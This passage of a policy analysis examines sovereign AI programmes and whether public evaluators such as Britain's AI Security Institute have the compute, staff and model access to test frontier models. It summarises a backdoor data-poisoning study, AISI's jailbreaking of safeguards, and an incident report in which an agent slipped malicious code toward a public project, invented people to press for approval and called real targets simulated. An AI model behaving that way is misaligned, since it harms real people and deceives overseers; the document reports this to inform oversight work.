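The UAE has bought computing on a scale that Switzerland cannot match, much of it from American companies. A government department is the lead sponsor of the Abu Dhabi cloud. Nvidia supplies the chips, the state-linked Emirati company G42 provides the underlying infrastructure, Oracle operates the service, and the consultancy Deloitte helps to set it up. The stated aims are to keep sensitive government data in the emirate and to run the government largely on AI by 2027.

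The cloud already works, so the first aim looks achievable. Independence from the United States was not really possible, because Washington can restrict the supply of advanced chips. If the contract ended, the government could keep the data but would need new operators.

A public evaluator in the UAE would have plenty of computing power but few obvious ways to use it to test the leading developers' models. The country became the first major foreign partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX has invested in OpenAI, so the state has a financial interest in a company it might want to examine. As an investor and host, it could perhaps obtain information that an ordinary government could not, but publishing bad news would cost it money. The most promising evaluators are probably at the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre that has trained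 the open-weight Falcon models since 2023 and began that work before most of the country's computing clusters existed.

### Britain's fund

Besides paying for public computing, the British government has set up a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund that takes stakes in start-ups to help promising AI companies grow and stay in Britain. It is too early to judge the result, but Alvey is a discouraging precedent, because foreign companies bought several of the large firms it had supported. A small stake does not usually let the government block a sale, so it would have to use its separate legal power to stop takeovers on national security grounds.

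The government may recover its money by selling its shares if a company does well. In the meantime, the shares are of little use to an inspector, because the engineers work for the companies and a shareholder's right to financial information does not include a right to test models. The state would also lose money if its own evaluator published a damaging report about a company in the fund. £500 million would pay for more than seven years of AISI at its present budget. Private investors might have backed the best of these companies anyway, so the fund may have made the least difference to the companies that earn it the highest returns.

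| Programme | Sovereignty goal | Result so far | What a public overseer could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea's model contest | 95 percent of the leading models' performance | About 75 percent in August 2026 | NIA's tests, ETRI's engineers, open-weight models |
| Apertus | An open model under Swiss control | Achieved, well behind the frontier | University staff and a fully inspectable model |
| UAE clusters | Government data and AI services at home | Working cloud with American chips and operator | Computing time, staff behind Falcon |
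| UK Sovereign AI Fund | AI companies that grow and stay in Britain | Too early to tell | Little beyond shares it could sell |

### Buying sovereignty from foreign companies

The Abu Dhabi cloud is one example of a large market. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a brief for Stanford HAI, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) used public information to examine the main products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments as AI sovereignty. They found Nvidia involved in building "AI factories", ready-made computing centres, in 25 countries, and counted 18 national partnerships with OpenAI. They concluded that these offers often shift a country's dependence without ending it. A country that replaces an American cloud with its own Nvidia machines still needs Nvidia, and would have to rewrite much of its software to switch to another chip maker.

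The sovereign clouds differ in how much control the customer gets. In the weakest version, the American company runs the service and adds technical protections, such as encryption keys that the customer keeps. In the middle version, a local company runs the American technology, which gives better protection against foreign legal demands. The strongest version is cut off from the company's worldwide network and sometimes from the internet, and mostly serves defence and intelligence agencies. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues take this as an implicit admission that such an order is possible.

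They do not conclude that governments should refuse these offers. They define sovereignty as a state's capacity to act deliberately and make its own decisions, which it can have while depending on others. On this view, a government gains agency if it can keep its records at home, give local developers their first access to advanced chips, or choose between suppliers. They recommend open-source AI partly because it widens that choice. Nearly every programme would fail a standard of full independence, but the softer standard is easy to abuse because almost any purchase gives a government some new option.

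A stricter standard would be based on what the purchase lets a public body examine. An isolated cloud would let an evaluator run dangerous tests on an open-weight model without leaking the results. OpenAI's partnerships give a country localised use of the company's models but, as Meinhardt and colleagues note, no way to inspect or modify the underlying systems.

A government could ask for inspection rights as a condition of its deal with an AI company. Finland similarly insisted on a Western-style containment building for its Soviet reactors. But the Soviet supplier needed the order, and an AI company with customers worldwide has less reason to make concessions to a small country. Iceland traded its language data for access to OpenAI's models. The UAE has much more to offer, with billions to spend and land and energy for data centres.

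## Whether public AI compute reaches evaluators

The British government promised AISI a share of its national AI computers before it had finished building them, so Britain is a good test of whether a sovereign computing programme supplies compute for evaluations.

### The AI Research Resource

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives British researchers, public bodies and small companies free time on supercomputers. Its £300 million first phase paid for Isambard-AI, in Bristol, and Dawn. Both use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that suit AI because they do many calculations at once. *Status of UK AI Supercomputing* (Alam, 2025) lists 168 Nvidia GPUs in Isambard-AI's first stage and 5,280 in its second, a total of 5,448, although the government's 2025 call for researchers gave 5,444. Dawn had 1,024 Intel GPUs. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) puts the Bristol machine's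 peak speed at 21 exaflops, or 21 billion billion calculations a second, at the low precision that AI models can use.

The previous Conservative government had also planned an £800 million supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh. The new Labour government shelved it in August 2024, together with £500 million for the AIRR, and said its predecessor had never budgeted the money. In June 2025 it revived the Edinburgh machine with up to £750 million. The machine should open in 2027 and run both scientific simulations and AI. In July 2025, the science ministry's *UK Compute Roadmap* (DSIT, 2025) committed more than £1 billion to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030.

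These plans explain the £1.5 billion of computing to which the AI Security Institute says it has priority access. That total covers both the AIRR and the national programme that includes Edinburgh. The government has so far spent about £336 million, less than a quarter of the total, on AIRR machines that researchers have been able to use.

UKRI, the state research funder, handles most applications. Its *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes a basic route through which a researcher at a British university, company or other eligible organisation can win up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, so this amounts to fewer than five GPUs running continuously. Small companies have had a separate route to 20,000 GPU-hours. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* offered between 200,000 and a million GPU-hours for science projects in areas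 such as nuclear fusion, materials and medicine.

A regulator could probably apply as a public body, but it would be competing with other applicants. Every call for time on Isambard-AI has attracted more demand than the machine could meet, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. UKRI aims to give successful applicants access about a month after they apply, and chooses partly at random when there isn't enough machine time. That is reasonable for research but of little use to an inspector who has two weeks to test a new model.

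### What AISI has run on Isambard-AI

When the government founded AISI in November 2023, it promised the institute "priority access" to the AIRR for evaluations and safety research (DSIT, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, 2023). The 2025 roadmap turned this into a guarantee of dedicated time, which AISI can divide among its projects as it likes. The Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British companies, received the same guarantee. DSIT did not say how many GPU-hours either would get.

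Isambard-AI's engineers planned from early on to support AISI's work. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024) explains that, because of this work, the machine has to meet national cyber-security standards and, for some uses, the government's rules on classified information.

AISI's best-known project on the machine is a study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful text in a model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, to test whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents to corrupt a larger model. About 250 documents were enough at every size to make a model produce gibberish whenever a secret trigger phrase appeared in its input. For the largest model, that was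 0.00016 percent of the training text. AISI staff worked on the study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers had to control the training data, so they could not have done the study by querying a commercial model.

Geodesic Research, a non-profit working with AISI, used Isambard-AI to test whether training a model on stories about badly behaved AI makes it behave badly. Models trained on invented news, research articles and fiction about deceptive AI became more deceptive, while those trained on similar texts about well-behaved AI became less so. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a later Geodesic paper, credits AISI's grant of time on Isambard-AI with making the work possible.

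AISI may also run unpublished evaluations on Isambard-AI, but both AISI projects that Bristol describes are research on models the researchers trained themselves. The website AI Tech Connect calls Isambard-AI AISI's "primary evaluation rig" and says AISI used it to test whether leading models would sabotage safety research. The study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), does not support this. It tested three Claude models and GPT-5, all closed, and does not mention Isambard-AI or any other supercomputer. It also used one of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play the user and simulate the tools. AI Tech Connect wrongly names Sonnet 4.6 in that role.

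### Test budgets

Most tests of AI agents, models that carry out a task over many steps, stop after a fixed number of tokens. A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of a word. The limit keeps tests cheap and comparable, and it did little harm when models tended to get stuck early.

In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI in March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular gave older and newer models much larger token budgets on their private hacking tasks. The models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens per attempt to the 50 million AISI allowed. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones.

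Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that solves 5 percent of tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30 percent with 50 million. That is between four and five doublings, so each adds a little over 5 points. The next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* later extended the work to other subjects. Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved results on software engineering by about 25 percent. On a set of health questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget. Extra tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

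AISI also estimated the longest hacking tasks, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that the best models could complete 80 percent of the time. The limit was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and about 14 hours with 50 million. Recent progress also looked about 60 percent faster with the larger token budget. A government that saw only the results from the smaller budget would therefore underestimate both the danger and how quickly it was growing.

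AISI would benefit if people believed that evaluators need more money, but Irregular found the same pattern with its own tasks. The samples are too small to give exact success rates, and AISI's evidence is strongest for hacking. Small token budgets are enough for some purposes. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, and that each open-weight model matched the same closed model whether the budget was 2.5 million or 50 million tokens.

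### How much of a supercomputer a test needs

AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models used 70 tasks, five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt:

70 × 5 × 2.5 million = 875 million tokens at most

With 50 million tokens per attempt, the maximum is 17.5 billion tokens. Dividing tokens by the number each GPU handles per hour gives GPU-hours. That speed depends on the model, the software and how many requests the GPUs process together, so it cannot be worked out from a machine's peak speed. The table therefore uses three assumed speeds. The last column covers attempts of a billion tokens, because AISI found that tasks that would take a person a week can need billions.

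| Assumed speed per GPU | 2.5 million tokens per attempt | 50 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens a second | 24,300 GPU-hours | 486,000 | 9.7 million |
| 100 tokens a second | 2,430 | 48,600 | 972,000 |
| 1,000 tokens a second | 243 | 4,860 | 97,200 |

If all 5,444 of its GPUs ran continuously, Isambard-AI would supply about 47.7 million GPU-hours over the 8,760 hours in a year. The 50-million-token test would use 0.1 percent of that at 100 tokens a second, and 1 percent at a very slow 10 tokens a second. By comparison, a University College London project that builds language models for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish has already used more than half a million GPU-hours.

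Prices suggest that the faster speeds are more realistic. AISI estimated that 100 million tokens of GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it had tested, cost $46. At that price, 17.5 billion tokens cost about $8,000. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, $8,000 pays for 4,000 GPU-hours, so the provider must be processing more than 1,000 tokens a second on each GPU or selling at a loss.

One test of one model therefore uses very little of a national supercomputer's capacity, but a large programme of long tests could exceed it. At 100 tokens a second, a hundred tests with a billion tokens per attempt would need about twice the compute Isambard-AI can supply in a year.

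Memory may limit an evaluator sooner than speed. Kimi K3, which AISI planned to test once its developer published the weights, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters take up 2,800 gigabytes, and an Isambard-AI GPU has about 96 gigabytes of memory. An evaluator would therefore need at least 30 GPUs working together to run the model. The basic UKRI award of 10,000 GPU-hours would be enough to run 32 GPUs for 13 days.

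### Closed models run on their developers' servers

This arithmetic applies only to models that an evaluator can copy onto its own machines. The most capable models in AISI's hacking tests have always been closed. Outsiders reach them through interfaces that the developers control, and the developer or its cloud partner supplies the GPUs. Even if the AIRR grew twentyfold, AISI could not use the extra chips to run more tests of closed Claude or GPT models, and a developer can still refuse access altogether.

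Overseers can use public GPUs to run open-weight models and national models whose builders hand over the weights, and for research such as the poisoning study. Even for open-weight models, an evaluator may prefer to rent GPUs. AISI says it ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without using the developers' own services, but it doesn't say whose computers it used. Test environments mostly need ordinary servers. One AISI environment simulates a company network of about 20 machines, which an agent has to break into and cross in 32 steps.

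For closed models, a state has to buy usage. A run of 100 million tokens cost AISI roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so the 17.5-billion-token test would cost about $15,000 at the same rate. The actual cost would be lower because many attempts end early. In the March study, the average attempt cost about $10 under a 50-million-token limit, or about $3,500 for 350 attempts.

Longer tasks would change this. Running ten such sets of tasks on thirty closed models in a year would cost an evaluator about $4.5 million at the full 50 million tokens per attempt. At a billion tokens per attempt, it would cost about $89 million, roughly AISI's entire annual budget. Prices for a given level of ability are falling quickly, but evaluators mostly want to test the newest and most expensive models.

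Some of this usage is free. Geodesic's paper on Isambard-AI also relied on credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate training text and judge the results. An evaluator that accepts free usage from a company has one more reason to stay on good terms with it. A budget for model usage would remove that reason and cost far less than a supercomputer.

The roadmap recommends rented cloud computing as a complement to public supercomputers, particularly for running trained models. The UK government says AISI's grant programme for outside researchers includes up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon.

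### Security at a test site

An evaluator also has to stop a model from doing harm during the test. In July 2026 AISI gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with internet access and without the developers' safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer rejected the code.

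The agents had not broken out of their virtual machines, which isolate a program from the rest of a computer system. AISI had left the internet open so that the agents could download tools, and it had no monitoring designed to watch tests as they ran. A general alarm alerted its security team to unusual traffic, and the team shut everything down within an hour, but some of the activity had begun three days earlier. AISI is now restricting which internet addresses agents can reach and will require staff to justify any internet access. It is also adding live monitoring that can block an agent.

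*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model wrongly described its real targets as simulated. A test site therefore cannot rely on the model to distinguish real targets from simulated ones.

A shared supercomputer is a poor place for this kind of test. Programs on Isambard-AI run directly on the hardware for speed, so its designers could not readily use virtual machines to keep users apart. An evaluator would probably do better to run an open-weight model on the supercomputer and put the agent's tools in a separate, closely watched system. That system needs its own budget and engineers.

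### Ageing hardware

Dawn stayed in the AIRR for little more than a year after the resource formally opened in July 2025. The University of Cambridge launched a new machine, Zenith, in June 2026, and UKRI took Dawn off its list in October. The government paid £36 million for the upgrade, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026), which gave Cambridge about six times as much computing power. Dawn had supported more than 350 projects, so the money spent on it was not wasted, but a buyer who had waited two years would have got much more for the same amount.

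Each of Zenith's AMD chips also has 288 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as each of Isambard-AI's. Ten of them could hold Kimi K3, which would take thirty of Isambard-AI's. Isambard-AI remains a strong machine, and slipped only from 11th to 13th in the world rankings between November 2025 and its first anniversary in July 2026. But as open-weight models grow, evaluators will have to use more of Isambard-AI's GPUs to test each one.

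Alam puts the total investment in Isambard-AI at more than £300 million over five years. That is about £60 million a year, which is close to AISI's whole annual budget, or about £1.26 per GPU-hour at full use. This is a fair price for research that keeps the machine busy, but AISI could rent the compute it needs for evaluations at a similar rate, so evaluations alone could not justify Isambard-AI's cost.

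Governments find it easier to announce a new machine than to pay for its replacement. In 2025 DSIT warned that most of Britain's public research computers would reach the end of their lives within 18 months, and promised regular replacement and multi-year funding. Replacing Isambard-AI every five years at its original price of £225 million would cost £45 million a year. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told Parliament in June 2026 that the department had no central record of when it bought the individual chips in Isambard-AI and Dawn. The universities that run the machines presumably have the dates, but DSIT should have them too because it plans the replacements.

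### The United States and Canada

The United States has much more public computing than Britain, but divides it between academic research and the national laboratories. In January 2023 a federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and estimated that it would need $2.6 billion over six years. A year later the National Science Foundation began with a smaller pilot, which combines time on existing federal machines with contributions from companies. OpenAI, for example, offered up to $1 million of model usage for research on safety, evaluations and effects on society.

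The NAIRR pilot includes access to closed models, which the British GPUs cannot supply. But the companies under study donate that access, and the pilot serves researchers and teachers. It does not guarantee government evaluators a share, whereas AISI has one.

The national laboratories run the largest public machines. Lawrence Livermore uses El Capitan mainly for work on the safety and reliability of nuclear weapons. Closed models usually stay on their developers' servers, but an OpenAI model runs on government hardware at Los Alamos, which shows that a developer will allow this if it trusts the security and wants the government as a customer. An evaluator with the same arrangement could run long tests without paying for each token or letting the developer see the questions.

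Canada, which DSIT lists among the biggest public spenders on computing, favours computing over its safety institute more than Britain does. In December 2024 its government committed up to 2 billion Canadian dollars, with up to 1 billion for public supercomputers and the rest for private data centres and for smaller companies that need computing time. A month earlier it had founded the Canadian AI Safety Institute with 50 million over five years, one-fortieth as much. Britain's AISI, at its present budget, would receive about a sixth of what Britain plans to spend on public computing by 2030. The Canadian institute's 10 million Canadian dollars a year would pay for about two dozen of the billion-token tests on closed models and leave nothing for salaries.

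## Who staffs public AI oversight

AISI, one of the largest public bodies that test frontier models, has only about a hundred people who can do this testing. Its counterparts abroad are mostly smaller, and all of them recruit from the same small pool of specialists as the companies whose models they examine.

### Headcount, budgets and pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint of a New York Times report from May 2026, gives roughly 100 employees in all. This is probably the same number reported loosely, since AISI also employs policy and administrative staff. The Star puts the government's total backing at £360 million. Ministers added £120 million in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).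 The Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million covers, but it equals nearly two years of AISI's present budget.

The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the AI Safety Institute until the Department of Commerce renamed it in 2025. It will receive about $10 million (£7.5 million) in 2026, roughly a ninth of the yearly budget of Britain's AISI. The Star says the American centre is smaller than AISI but doesn't give its headcount. The centre can ask the national laboratories for help with nuclear questions, so its budget understates the expertise it can draw on. But its duties may grow faster than its budget. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, a bill before the House of Representatives would also have it track how far AI systems are improving themselves.

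In May 2024 the European Commission planned to give its AI Office more than 140 staff. That target includes lawyers, economists, assistants and people who promote AI research, so it gives little indication of how many inspectors the office would have. The office is part of the Commission and pays staff on EU scales. It has hired technology specialists as contract agents, who can usually stay for no more than six years. When South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, it planned to grow to about 30 people.

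AISI pays staff other than senior leaders up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000). Most American federal salaries stop at about $200,000. The Star reports that many of AISI's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Such packages usually include shares earned over several years, so they are not directly comparable with a salary, but a $4 million package spread over four years would pay about five times AISI's maximum each year.

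### Where the staff came from

Besides its senior recruits from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, AISI has drawn staff from the intelligence agencies, according to The Star. Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director in May 2026, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ. Ian Hogarth, who helped to found AISI and now chairs it, was a technology investor. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, leads a team that tries to get past models' safeguards. After studying at Harvard, he chose AISI over a job in San Francisco.

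The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor visas, according to its guidance for applicants. Its other jobs follow the civil service's nationality rules. Britain can therefore recruit evaluators trained by companies and other countries, which weakens the argument that it must first train its own.

Security vetting is the main limit on hiring from abroad. The two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. Not every job needs clearance, but work with the intelligence agencies often does. A national model project could help if it trained people who already lived in the country, although such projects also hire foreigners.

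### Whether national models train evaluators

AISI's first staff could not have come from Britain's sovereign AI programme. When AISI opened in November 2023, the government had only just announced Isambard-AI, and Britain had no national language model whose builders AISI could recruit.

Neither AISI nor The Star mentions anyone who moved to the institute from a national model project or a public supercomputing centre. This is weak evidence, because a recruitment page names the most famous employers and a newspaper picks the most striking careers. AISI could provide much better evidence by publishing how many of its technical staff came from each kind of employer. The closest cases elsewhere are ETRI in South Korea and Inria in France, which do AI research and have ties to their national evaluators, but those ties do not show that anyone changed jobs.

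Building a national model and testing AI for dangers require only some of the same skills. The Star describes Davies's team using a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. The team needed experience in attacking models and enough knowledge of biology to recognise a dangerous answer, and people learn neither by training a national model. AISI's data-poisoning study drew more on the skills they do learn, because its researchers trained their own models. People from a project such as Apertus could have done much of that work.

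The state still paid for part of AISI's expertise. Partly publicly funded universities trained many of the researchers who now work for the companies and for AISI, and GCHQ trained Beaumont. Universities and GCHQ are permanent institutions with broad purposes, more like the American weapons laboratories than a programme to build a national product.

### The break-up of AISI's department

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and within days broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department. He merged DSIT with the business and trade department and returned digital policy to the culture department (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026).

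A minister said that AISI would become part of the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as Saran (2026) reports in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. The research funder UKRI, which allocates time on the public AI supercomputers, moved to the new business and science department. DSIT, which no longer exists, had guaranteed AISI dedicated time on those machines, so AISI now depends on another department to honour that guarantee. At the end of November, AISI's website still listed it as part of DSIT.

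The move has advantages. AISI now sits beside the government's AI Taskforce, which is led by Ollie Ilott (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026), who was AISI's first director. AISI no longer shares a department with most of the officials who support British technology companies. The separation is incomplete because Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, holds posts in both the Cabinet Office and the business department.

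A unit close to the prime minister depends heavily on the prime minister's interest. The Central Policy Review Staff, which scrutinised Concorde, also worked at the centre of government and lasted only twelve years. AISI is a directorate of a department rather than a separate public body like France's IRIA, so a prime minister can move it without new legislation.

So far AISI has been fairly durable. It has served three prime ministers from two parties, kept its main work through a change of name, and received more money after its department ceased to exist. Its leadership has been less stable. Beaumont was still interim director in May, but Henry de Zoete was director by September. At the end of that month Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, stopped working full-time for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)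 credits Leung with helping to build AISI's technical research. Leung remains as vice-chair and has taken a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

### Parliament's request for a meeting

In July 2026 the House of Commons committee that scrutinises the business department asked to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI, business and the future of work. Its chair, Liam Byrne, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that nobody had confirmed the meeting until that week, almost two months after the request. AISI then offered a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, told de Zoete that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

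The delay has innocent explanations. AISI was changing departments and directors, and Parliament was on its summer break for much of the time. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) welcomed the committee's plan for a hearing on AI security and agreed to meet in October. But Narayan is a minister, and members of Parliament also need to question the scientists.

Scientists at the US Atomic Energy Commission could take their objections to a well-informed committee of Congress, whereas Byrne had to write a letter of complaint. If AISI's access to Parliament depends on ministers, its staff may have nowhere to take a warning that ministers dislike.

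### The letter of 29 November

Ministers did not suppress AISI's most prominent warning. AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 29 November. The next day Burnham read parts of it to a committee of senior members of Parliament, and the government published it (AI Security Institute, 2026).

According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. They also warned that AI companies are using AI to build their next models. In the passage Burnham read out (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*), they said they were highly uncertain but believed that AI's capabilities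 could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

Published accounts of the letter mention no request for staff, money or legal powers. The letter added to AISI's work. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham. It also said that AISI would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want independent evaluations. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) had already given AISI a part in planning the response to serious incidents involving AI agents.

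The £120 million came a month before the letter, so it was not a response to these new tasks. Wallich, an interviewee with links to AISI, called for more people in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Speaking in a personal capacity, Wallich said government capacity had to grow faster because the gap between AI's capabilities and oversight was still widening.

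AI companies are adding to their research effort without hiring. According to the letter, as reported in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares, and AI led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. A public evaluator with a hundred specialists would have to use AI agents on a similar scale to keep up.

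Faisal also reports in the letter that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra missed known safety violations in 19 percent of transcripts when AISI tested it as a reviewer, and in 51 percent when it could also see the model's written reasoning. A public evaluator that replaced its staff with such a model would therefore miss many problems, and might not know which.

### Retention

The Star says some staff call their time at AISI a government "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. For every hundred technical staff, AISI would have to replace fifty a year if the average stay were two years, or twenty-five if it were four. Short stays also make vetting difficult, because a specialist who comes from abroad for two years would usually not qualify for the lower levels of clearance until about the time they leave.

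These numbers are illustrative. AISI publishes how many technical staff it has but not how many have left. The pay gap gives staff a reason to leave, but Leung's departure from full-time work does not show that they leave because of it, since hers had nothing to do with pay.

People have joined AISI despite its salaries, which is the best answer to concerns about pay. It offers them early access to leading models, influence over policy and work they consider important. Departures are not a complete loss, because former staff can take good testing methods into companies. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) say in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that a British AI assurance industry of more than 12,500 people has grown up around AISI. This gives AISI too much credit, because the government published nearly the same figure in November 2024, when AISI was a year old, and most of those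 people work on ordinary commercial systems.

AISI could afford to pay more. Paying its twenty most sought-after specialists £500,000 each instead of £145,000 would cost an extra £7.1 million a year, about a tenth of its budget. Some companies would still offer more, but staff who care about the work might accept the smaller gap. The difficulty is political, since ministers would have to defend paying officials several times the prime minister's salary and explain to other civil servants with scarce skills why they earn less.

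To reach people it cannot employ, the AI Security Institute also offers more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. Grant holders can study safety, but a government cannot send them to inspect a company at short notice.

### Closeness to AI companies

Staff who come from AI companies, and may return to them, could be too lenient with past or future employers. AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It now tests those companies' models and has a research partnership with Google DeepMind.

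Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining AISI to avoid a conflict of interest. The Star reports that the company's value could soon reach $900 billion, up from about $4 billion at the start of 2023. At that valuation, a holding worth $1 million in early 2023 might be worth as much as $225 million, before dilution from later share issues. Hogarth handled the conflict properly, but few public bodies could expect every specialist to give up potential gains on that scale.

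In another case, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, accepted a senior role at Anthropic while planning to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of research, much of it related to AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked the government what assessment it had made before agreeing, and how it would protect commercially valuable information. Clifford does not work for AISI, but such overlaps are likely because British AI policy has few senior people.

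Companies can also influence a public laboratory without hiring anyone. The Treasury is spending £100 million on a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will give it up to £200 million of free model usage. The laboratory's scientists will rely on those companies, although it will not oversee them.

AISI's published record is the main evidence against the charge that it is too friendly to the industry. The institute says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and its team broke the safeguards on a new OpenAI model in about six hours. Its letter to Burnham was not favourable to the industry either. But AISI keeps much of its research private and shares some of it only with government agencies and companies. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the unpublished findings are equally critical, or whether AISI treats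 its staff's former employers differently from other companies.

Evaluators without experience in AI companies would have fewer conflicts of interest but would know less about how developers work. Staff from a national model project would have their own loyalties. A waiting period before staff could join an AI company would reduce the temptation to please future employers, but it would make AISI jobs less attractive to people who already give up a lot of pay to work there. Banning staff from holding shares in the companies they test, and publishing results by default, would deter fewer recruits.

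The same problem will grow if evaluators work inside the companies, as Burnham suggested to Parliament when he set out his principles. The American nuclear regulator moves its resident inspectors to new sites after several years so that they do not come to identify with the plant. AISI could do the same, though it has far fewer staff and far fewer companies to send them to.

### A separate purchase

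The British government pays for oversight staff separately from its sovereign AI projects. In October 2026 the Treasury listed £120 million for the AI Security Institute (AISI) under security, and £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund under homegrown capability. None of the fund's money has to go towards training evaluators. The American and Canadian governments also fund their equivalent institutes separately from their public computing.

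A sovereign programme can still help with recruitment. AISI advertises its computing resources to applicants alongside its access to leading models, and a researcher who wants to train models from scratch has a reason to choose an institute with time on Isambard-AI. This only helps if AISI already has the money to hire. Isambard-AI's £225 million purchase price would cover the pay of a hundred specialists at AISI's top salary for about 15 years, before pensions and payroll taxes.

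## Whether evaluators get access to the models

AISI probably had enough staff and computing power to test Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, when it came out on 1 September 2026. But Anthropic reportedly gave the model to comparable American organisations and not to AISI. Evaluators depend on developers for access to closed models, and the kind of access they get limits what they can conclude.

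### What each level of access can establish

An evaluator without access to a model can still read what its developer publishes. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares Anthropic's technical report on the two models with four of its earlier reports and with reports from OpenAI and Google. The analysts judged how open and checkable the reports were but did not test the models. This method can show that a claim is vague or missing, but not whether a clear claim is true.

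| Access | What an evaluator can do | What it can conclude | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the public product | Ask questions, set tasks, try to get round safeguards | How the product treats an ordinary user or attacker | Rare failures, and abilities that the safeguards hide |
| Querying with safeguards removed | Set the same tasks without refusals or filters | Roughly what the model could do if its safeguards failed | Abilities the model does not show in a test |
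| Inspecting the weights | Run the model privately, retrain it, study its internal workings | Whether safeguards survive tampering | Where a behaviour came from |
| Seeing training records | Read the training data and logs, and examine earlier versions | Why the model behaves as it does | What users do with it after release |

Querying is a poor way to find rare failures. If a model gives dangerous help in one conversation out of 10,000, an evaluator who holds 1,000 conversations has a 90 percent chance of seeing no such conversation. If the public held a million conversations a day with the same model, it would give dangerous help about 100 times a day.

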